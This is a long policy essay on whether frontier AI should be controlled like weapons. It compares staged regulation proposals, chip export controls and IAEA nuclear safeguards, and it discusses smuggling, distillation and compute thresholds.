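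The 2025 essay makes two large concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which matters when the question is whether AI is a weapon. They also admit that some resilience policies, including support for open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

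Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why nonproliferation gets harder over time. Building the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

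Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to harden power grids, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She admits that the buffer may be too short. By AISI's measure, the buffer for hacking is now about half a year, and many hospitals would struggle to replace their old computers in that time.

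### Whether people are safer if everyone has it

Some critics go further and argue that AI is safest when as many people as possible have it, much as some gun advocates think armed citizens are the best protection against armed criminals. Ben Thompson leans this way on Stratechery, where he favors open models. He argues that the incentives to build rival models are too strong for a few responsible stewards to keep AI to themselves, so it will spread and defenders will need it too.

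If defenders need AI, that is a reason to give it to defenders. It is a reason to give it to everyone only if attackers will get it anyway, or if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that unequal access helped by letting selected defenders fix software flaws before attackers used them.

The comparison with guns is also loose. A gun protects its owner mainly by frightening or stopping an attacker, so the owner has to know who the attacker is, and deterrence works better if the attacker wants to live. AI protects mainly by finding weaknesses so that people can repair them. This works even against an attacker nobody can identify, but only if repair is possible. We can therefore infer little about AI from evidence on gun ownership, whether that evidence favors owning guns or not.

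Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which scholars of war define as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the idea to published research. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

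Imagine a town with a thousand offices and an AI model, free to download, that can find the weakness in any lock.

- **Defenders can patch.** The offices have electronic locks of a single make. A burglar uses the model to discover how to open them. The manufacturer uses the same model, discovers the same flaw and sends a correction to every lock overnight. After a few rounds of this the locks are better than they would have been if nobody had had the model.
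- **Defenders cannot patch.** The locks are mechanical, and a master key opens every door in a building. The burglar discovers how to make the master key. The manufacturer discovers it too, but can only send locksmiths to replace a thousand locks. Both sides have the same model and the same knowledge, and for months the burglar is much better off.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys. They contrast this with software, where programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it over the internet. Some biological viruses are more like the locks, since there is still no vaccine against HIV. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage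 in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

Software doesn't always behave like the electronic locks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A patch also doesn't protect an organisation that can't install it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that poorly funded organisations with outdated systems face better-equipped attackers but can't adopt AI defences.

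Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform run by Clem Delangue, offers an example in favour of openness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used an open Chinese model to help defend itself against a breach by OpenAI, and that Delangue thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both examples can hold, since Hugging Face has many engineers who can put a model to work the same afternoon and most hospitals don't. Whether wide possession is sensible or dangerous therefore depends on whether defenders can find and repair weaknesses quickly.

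### What the replies establish

Smith's point on Noahpinion that AI agents might carry out an attack themselves is also a reply to the comparison with factories. Industrial machines could not plan, and making and using poison gas took chemists, loaders and drivers, any of whom could refuse to take part or call the police.

Patel shows how much such people matter with two examples. East German border guards refused to shoot their fellow citizens in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Patel uses these examples to argue that AI systems should have a robust sense of morality. A society also loses this protection when an attacker no longer needs human accomplices. This reply succeeds against anyone who finds the industrial precedent reassuring, but it does not show that the state should own AI, since a ministry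 could use obedient agents as badly as a company could.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. It objects that they infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies. Even a technology unlike anything before it can have gradual effects at first. But the reply says their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because defenders must not slow down while adversaries speed up.

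Another reply is that banning a use works only on people the law can deter or catch. Banks and car companies have addresses, assets and lawyers, so regulation by use suits them. It works less well on a fraudster abroad, and hardly at all on someone who wants to start a plague and expects to die in it. No punishment afterwards would make up for the deaths. Laws against bombing face the same difficulty, so governments also restrict explosives.

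This reply is a sound objection to relying on use bans alone to prevent catastrophes. It doesn't apply to resilience measures, such as an email filter or a DNA supplier's refusal to fill an order, because these work even if nobody ever identifies the attacker. It also doesn't show that the model is the right thing to restrict. Restricting the model becomes hard to avoid only when an attack needs no scarce material and defenders can't fix the weakness in time.

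The critics' broadest claim is that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, but a general technology can include a few capabilities that deserve separate control. Chemistry is also very general, and governments single out nerve agents without putting the same controls on paint. AI's generality is therefore a good reason to leave most AI alone, but it doesn't rule out controlling the exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model lacks the context of a request. That is persuasive for an email, which is harmless in most hands. It is much less persuasive for detailed instructions on making a virus spread more easily, because few people need them for an innocent purpose, and most of those who do work in laboratories that a company could check.

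This reply is right about the reason for control, but the falling costs Toner describes limit what control can achieve. If a dangerous capability becomes cheap within a year or two, restricting it will only delay its spread. Toner still thinks the delay is worth having, and favours keeping new frontier models private while power companies and hospitals prepare.

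## The case for borrowing only some weapons controls

If restricting a dangerous capability only delays its spread, governments have to decide which capabilities are worth delaying and how to use the time gained. Some writers therefore take a position between treating AI as a weapon and regulating only its uses. They want controls to depend on what a model can do and on how many other models can already do it, so a model might deserve strict control at first and almost none two years later.

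### Aircraft now, perhaps nuclear material later

Dario Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but he doesn't want American law to treat his own company's models like nuclear weapons. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model a regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration.

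Under Amodei's proposal, any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to let a qualified outsider test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. This power would cover only those four risks, so officials couldn't use it to block a chatbot because they disliked its politics. Amodei welcomed a recent executive order as a small step in this direction.

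Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also give an independent evaluator its unredacted report and access to its best models, and the evaluator would publish any disagreements. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

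Anthropic is less definite than its chief executive about the power to block a model, and offers legislators several options. An agency might fine a company, forbid it to release more models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict one already in use. To prevent political favouritism, the law could require the agency to go to court, to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need more than an opinion that its model was dangerous. But if the agency's scientists saw a danger that the evaluator had missed, they could do nothing until they found fault with the evaluation.

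Until 2026 Amodei supported only transparency laws. He explains that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its own future models, it found that trivial ones could take up 95% of the effort while the list missed some of the biggest risks. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model has now made the risks clear enough for binding rules. He also thinks the strongest systems may one day, perhaps soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity rather than just public safety. They might then need harsher rules, which he doesn't specify.

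The same essay describes AI's effect on world politics as "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and urges democracies to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. It looks inconsistent to regulate AI like aircraft at home while restricting it like a nuclear weapon abroad. Timing partly explains the difference, because a rule about releases applies to a model that already exists, whereas a chip sold today may train models for years. But if future models are alarming enough to justify an embargo now, they also justify drafting the harsher domestic rules now.

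### Why biology may need stricter rules than hacking

Amodei gives biology as his example of a risk that might call for harsher rules, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. Anthropic adds that a virus copies itself, passes from person to person and evolves, so a small release can cause a large outbreak without further effort by the attacker. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but a hospital can restore lost files from a backup, while it can't bring back patients who die.

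How close AI is to that stage depends partly on whether it can replace hands-on experience. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, described an exercise in which people planned a simulated biological attack with the help of language models. The models' answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than what was already on the internet. O'Keefe thought later models might be more useful if they could help an attacker troubleshoot while working. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. This is the change O'Keefe was worried about, though it doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon.

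### Buying time and withholding chips

Toner separates two goals that people often confuse. A government may want to limit who can build the most powerful systems of the day, or it may want to stop novices from engineering smallpox. Export controls on chips can help with the first goal because those systems need enormous data centres. Her point about falling costs applies to the second, and no export control will stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Restriction can therefore only delay terrorists and allow time to adapt.

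Besides holding back open releases, Toner suggests gaining time by forecasting new capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices. In 2025 she thought the time to prepare for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. She doesn't extend the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none living with machines smarter than themselves. Amodei's test for loss of control therefore needs a separate justification.

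O'Keefe's plan is mainly suited to the goal of limiting who can build the strongest systems. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out a policy of promoting peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would hold frontier AI systems to common safety standards, leaving models without dangerous capabilities to national policy.
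- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, through cash, cheap access to models or help in adapting them.
- They would keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights from states outside the agreement.

The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the restrictions stop outsiders from undercutting it. A central body would write the standards, each state would put them into its own law, and inspectors and fellow members would check compliance. A state that cheated could lose its supply of chips. When O'Keefe was writing, more than 90% of the chips' value came from the United States and its democratic allies.

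O'Keefe admits that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nobody knows whether states could verify such an agreement at an acceptable cost. Sharing also creates the risk that a member could collect chips and model weights and then leave. Amodei proposes a similar coalition, and credits export controls with much of America's lead in AI. His version would start with democracies and include mutual defence, which might make it harder to persuade China that the safety rules are not a weapon against it.

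### One capability in three steps

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 shows how controls might change as a capability spreads.

**One closed model has the capability.** In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Control is easiest and least disruptive at this point, because only one company has the model and the public loses nothing it already had. The government can require outside tests, make the company protect the weights from theft, and limit access to vetted defenders. This gives the makers of browsers and operating systems a head start on fixing flaws.

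Several closed models now have the capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month. One company's restraint achieves little if a competitor will sell to anybody, so voluntary limits have to become common rules. Companies need to meet the same testing standards and warn each other about abusers, so that a customer banned by one can't move to another. They can also give many more defenders access, including hospitals and water companies. Secrecy is no longer realistic, but the companies can still see attackers using their models and cut them off.

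**An open-weight model has the same capability.** AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. A developer can still reduce a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Once the weights are public, limits on equally capable closed models mostly hinder defenders. A government should then lift those limits, pay for repairs, and focus on what only the newest closed models can do.

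It is hard to tell how much the delay achieved. In the autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because an equally capable open model, GLM-5.3, had been out for over a month without a disaster. A flood of critical software vulnerabilities, called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but nervously. GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about April, because selected defenders had by then spent months repairing software with Mythos, though the October vulnerabilities suggest that they needed longer.

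With a contagious virus, the last step would be far worse. Stricter rules might postpone it, but the falling costs Toner describes apply to biology too, so even rules modelled on those for nuclear material would probably not do so forever. Governments would have to use the delay to build defences, some of which take years, such as DNA screening, which Anthropic also recommends, and surveillance for unknown diseases. AISI's estimate that open models trail by several months covers only hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

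### Thresholds, permanence and delay

Critics object that the thresholds for such controls are vague, although the numbers themselves are precise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is the one Spencer Ackerman objected to, 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But compute is only loosely related to danger, and nobody can count a model's victims before its release. The bill's standard for adequate safety is vaguer still, because it requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and somebody would have to weigh benefits such as faster programming against a small chance of a plague.

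Supporters can reply that the compute threshold is only needed to select which models to test. An airport metal detector can't recognise a hijacker, but it helps guards decide whom to search, and a false alarm delays a passenger by only a few minutes. However, a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold would go untested. When Anthropic endorsed a Californian law with a compute threshold, it conceded that the law might miss some powerful models, and falling costs will make this more common. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even though falling costs are a reason to lower it.

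Raising the threshold would at least free more models from control, which partly answers the fear that temporary controls become permanent. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and Anthropic wants annual reviews. But a review wouldn't end the controls automatically, and Congress took more than 40 years to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board. Toner thinks some supporters of restriction have invited suspicion by arguing in public as if the delay should last indefinitely when they privately want a year or two. They could specify in the law when the restrictions end. For example, limits on a hacking model might lapse once an open-weight model passed the same tests, unless legislators voted to renew them.

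The objection that stricter rules will come too late is harder to answer. Amodei worries that policymakers are at least a year behind the technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Amodei published five more principles for legislation on 30 November, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

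Amodei wants to wait before adopting the harsher powers because rules written before a risk is visible tend to aim at the wrong things. That objection also applies if Congress passes the powers now but leaves them dormant until a model fails a particular test, and a broad emergency power would invite the favouritism he wants to prevent. Anthropic suggests a compromise for imminent catastrophes. The agency could act at once, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it. That could work for a closed model, which its owner can switch off. An order issued a week after a model's weights were published would achieve little, so anyone who favours control by stages has good reason to settle the rules for publishing weights first.

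### What would differ in practice

Suppose a company builds a model that can break into networks far better than any rival but is no help in making a biological virus. Leopold Aschenbrenner would want a model that powerful inside a government project, and Dwarkesh Patel would let the company sell it and ban the cyberattacks. Under the staged approach, the company would keep the model, an outsider would test it, and vetted defenders would use it for some months before everyone else could. If the model could guide a novice through making a contagious virus, the staged approach would be much closer to weapons control, and the company might never be allowed to publish the weights.

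The staged approach does least to address fears about the companies' power. Anthropic mainly asks for reports on riskier models that a company uses only internally. Amodei agrees that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. But a veto over releases doesn't settle Ben Thompson's question of whether the state could overrule a company, because a company strong enough to defy the state could use its best model internally without releasing it.

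## Is there a scarce material to guard? Uranium, plutonium and AI chips

Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both start by singling out developers who train models with a great deal of compute. That works only if a government can find out who has enough chips. Writers who think governments can do this often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. The comparison is about how AI could be controlled, not whether it is dangerous enough to need control.

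### What an inspector can weigh

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb is hard to produce. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. A state that wants bomb material must therefore either enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, or irradiate uranium in a reactor and separate out the plutonium chemically. Both routes require large plants, and both materials give off radiation that instruments can measure. The basic design of a simple bomb has been public for decades, but it is of little use without the material.

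The agency's inspection system, known as safeguards, relies on this. A government first declares the type, quantity, location and purpose of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. Inspectors then check the declaration, a process that the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares to auditing a bank. They compare a plant's books with the state's reports, then confirm that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the rooms where the material is kept. Inspectors also collect environmental samples, because a trace of plutonium can reveal work that the state never declared.

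Anyone who secretly diverts nuclear material has to make the plant's records match what inspectors find. The glossary's examples include borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing real fuel with dummies. A plant that handles powders and liquids never measures them perfectly, so a thief could also hide small removals over time in the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, which accountants call "material unaccounted for".

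Inspectors can't pursue every gram, so the agency works with "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors visit more often where the time is shorter.

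These figures are not physical minimums. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. Estimates in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* suggest that a highly skilled designer could get a 20-kiloton explosion, about the size of the one at Nagasaki, from 3 kg. Moore explains that the agency would need about twice as many inspections if it adopted the American figure, and it is already short of money. So even the best-established form of technology control uses a threshold that depends partly on a budget. But the physics doesn't change, so a designer of a given skill needs about as much plutonium for a bomb today as thirty years ago.

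### What inspectors missed

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no significant diversion of material. A British minister admitted that November that Iraq had nevertheless got round the safeguards and was trying to develop a bomb (Hansard, 1991). The inspectors had checked only what Iraq declared. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha, a research centre they were already visiting.

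One speaker in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews about inspections in the 1990s, says Iraq made it "absolutely clear" that reforms had to address undeclared activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access. According to a count published by the American Nuclear Society, 136 states have such protocols in force, more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements.

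Inspectors had far greater powers to search Iraq after its defeat than before, but they did not uncover everything quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released a good deal of information about its centrifuges only after Hussein Kamel, a lieutenant-general, left the country in August 1995.

The measurements worked in North Korea, where the agency's samples indicated in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, the government refused. It later expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the nonproliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration more than a decade before the test, but they had no power to act on it.

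### How far chips resemble uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the comparison. It argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models.

The computing power used for AI is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, which is impossible with a file that the user has already copied. Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. It also comes from very few firms. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, and one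 Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that print their finest circuits.

On the last point, chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Controlling AI chips would also leave most people unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

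However, chips aren't radioactive, so a customs officer can't find a crate of them with a radiation detector. A data centre may be underground or inside another industrial building. An inspector who finds it still doesn't know what its chips are computing, and Sastry and colleagues accept that finding out raises privacy problems.

They also note that a chip processes data, so it corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium. Unlike the uranium in a bomb, a chip is not used up and can train one model after another, so a few successful smuggling runs might supply several projects. But chips lose their usefulness far sooner than plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A ten-year-old chip is almost useless for training a frontier model, so a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling them.

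The most serious difference is that the finished product of AI training, a model's weights, can be sent over the internet. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them legally, doesn't need the training cluster, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium. Sastry and colleagues say there is no obvious nuclear parallel.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Take a model right at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip then does about 3.5×10²¹ operations, and

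10²⁶ ÷ (3.5×10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Sastry and colleagues give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, so these chips would draw about 37 megawatts, not counting cooling. The run would cost about $390 million at the rental price they use, $5.60 an hour for each chip. An operation this large is too big for terrorists to hide in a garage, though a wealthy government might be able to hide it inside a mountain.

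The finished model is much smaller. A model with two trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes if each weight is stored in one byte. It fits on a pocket-sized disk, and a fast but ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send it abroad in about four and a half hours.

Running the model takes far fewer than 29,000 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights, although a practical system would need a few more. Those 25 chips would take more than 300 years to train the same model. A company that serves millions of people needs many chips to run its models, but an attacker needs only enough for his own use. Controlling chips can therefore make a frontier model hard to create, but it does much less to stop someone who has obtained the weights from using it.

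There is also no critical mass of chips. A developer with half as many can train for twice as long, and one with 7,000 would need a little under 14 months. Nuclear inspectors estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar estimate for AI would have to account for both how many chips a developer has and how long it can run them, and would need revising whenever someone invented a more efficient way to train.

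### When the computer was a desktop

The United States has tried to ration computing power before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of high-performance computers, partly because rivals might use them to design nuclear weapons. Officials measured the machines in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996 exporters could generally sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China or Russia without an individual licence. The government then raised the limit repeatedly, sometimes twice within a year, until it reached 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, about 27 times the 1996 level.

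The export limits changed because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer surrounded by tanks, boasting that the machine was powerful enough to fall under the export rules. Buyers abroad could also link many cheap computers into a cluster that did the work of one restricted machine. Keeping the old limits would have burdened honest exporters and done little to keep computing power from a weapons laboratory.

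This is a problem for any control that depends on a fixed number. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year, and the computer controls of the 1990s show what happens without such reviews. But today's chip controls won't necessarily fail in the same way. Weapons designers in the 1970s had managed with far slower machines, so the computing power they needed was fixed and soon became cheap. An AI developer who wants to match the best in the world needs more compute every year. A control that keeps a country a few years behind in chips can therefore hold it back from the frontier, even when older chips are plentiful. Supply was also less concentrated in the 1990s, when buyers didn't depend on one designer and one factory for most of the restricted goods.

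### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to hold back China. King & Spalding, a law firm, lists further rules in October 2023, October 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. There were so many because companies could design chips to get around the limits. Nvidia, for example, had designed a chip for China, the H800, that fell just outside the first limits, so officials rewrote them in 2023 to include it.

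The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips around the world. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and later repealed most of it, including a control on model weights.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on chip sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for licensing certain chips. A maker may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

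Much of American chip policy aims to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, while nuclear safeguards aim to stop a state from getting enough material for even one bomb. The United States may have good reasons for wanting to stay ahead, and letting a rival have half as much can serve that purpose. No government would sell a rival weapons-grade plutonium on those terms. Because the aims differ, the success or failure of the chip policy is only limited evidence of whether a chip control could keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands.

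Unlike uranium, chips can also be used by a customer on another continent. A Chinese company that can't import an H100 may be able to rent one in Malaysia. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A company could still rent chips in a data centre that somebody else owned.

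BIS tried to close that gap with its rule of November 2026, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already providing this much compute to such companies had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

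"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 doing 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. With that many, the 10²⁶-operation run would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to catch anybody who rents a frontier-sized cluster in one place. The rule also adds together data centres whose networks let them work as one, so a customer could not avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of forty such centres. Forty unconnected centres would escape that provision, but training one model across them would be very inconvenient.

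The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt. The second exemption suggests how widely the chips are used, since the same hardware can recommend products or train a frontier model.

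The rule brings export control closer to nuclear safeguards by covering later changes of use. A data centre's owner may not buy chips to serve a local bank and then rent them to a Chinese AI company. Unlike nuclear safeguards, however, the rule doesn't provide for seals, cameras or international inspectors. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", which must extend to a customer's indirect owners. This leaves the checking to sellers, some of whom would lose a large contract if they found out who was behind a company.

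### How many chips have leaked

According to Stan, officials suspect that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, passed Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. These are suspicions about one firm, though it is a very large customer of Nvidia's.

The courts have provided firmer evidence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. Workers in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious brand. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, less than a fifth of what the 100-day run would need.

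Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who are caught. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The lowest figure is about a third of the 29,000 chips in the example, the central one is nearly five times as many, and the highest is more than ten times as many. In practice the chips would be scattered among many buyers. Still, nuclear inspectors would not accept accounts that left them unsure whether the missing material was enough for a third of a bomb or for ten bombs.

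The estimate is so uncertain because nobody keeps a complete registry of where AI chips go. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among their possible policies. It would give inspectors records to check, which the export rules do not. Iraq showed that records can be accurate but incomplete, so a registry would have to start at the factories, where a country can't leave a chip out of its declaration. That is easier while so few factories make AI chips. But Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and the chips made there would not be in anybody else's registry.

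### Getting the same model from less compute

Even a perfect register of AI chips would become less informative over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

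If the eight-month rate continues, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 760 in roughly three and a half. A Chinese company could then rent the necessary chips without coming under the November rule. Reaching that point would take just over two years at the faster rate and about six at the slower one.

The leaders benefit from the same discoveries, if they learn of them, and can spend the savings on an even better model. A country with ten times the chips may therefore keep its lead. But, as Helen Toner warned, that lead won't stop novices from getting older capabilities once they become cheap.

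Distillation further reduces the computation needed to imitate a strong model. A developer asks the strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained this way on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own large model, R1. One had 32 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8×10²⁰ operations. An H100 could do that in a little over three weeks, but it would need almost 8,000 years for the run of 10²⁶ operations.

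That comparison understates the computing that distillation depends on. DeepSeek had already trained R1, and it started the 32-billion-parameter model from one that Alibaba had trained using perhaps 100,000 chip-days. DeepSeek didn't have to repeat Alibaba's work, because Alibaba had published that model's weights. A developer can also distil a foreign company's model by buying access to it as a customer, although the company may notice and close the account. Controls on chips don't stop this, because the expensive computing happens in the foreign company's own data centre and the developer receives the results over the internet, whereas enriched uranium has to be physically transported.

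A distilled model usually remains weaker than its teacher model, which must be trained first, especially on problems unlike the examples it learned from. Distillation may help a developer follow several months behind the frontier, but it is a poor way to overtake the leaders. It therefore weakens controls meant to contain a known capability more than controls meant to decide who reaches a new one.

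### What would show that chips are still a chokepoint

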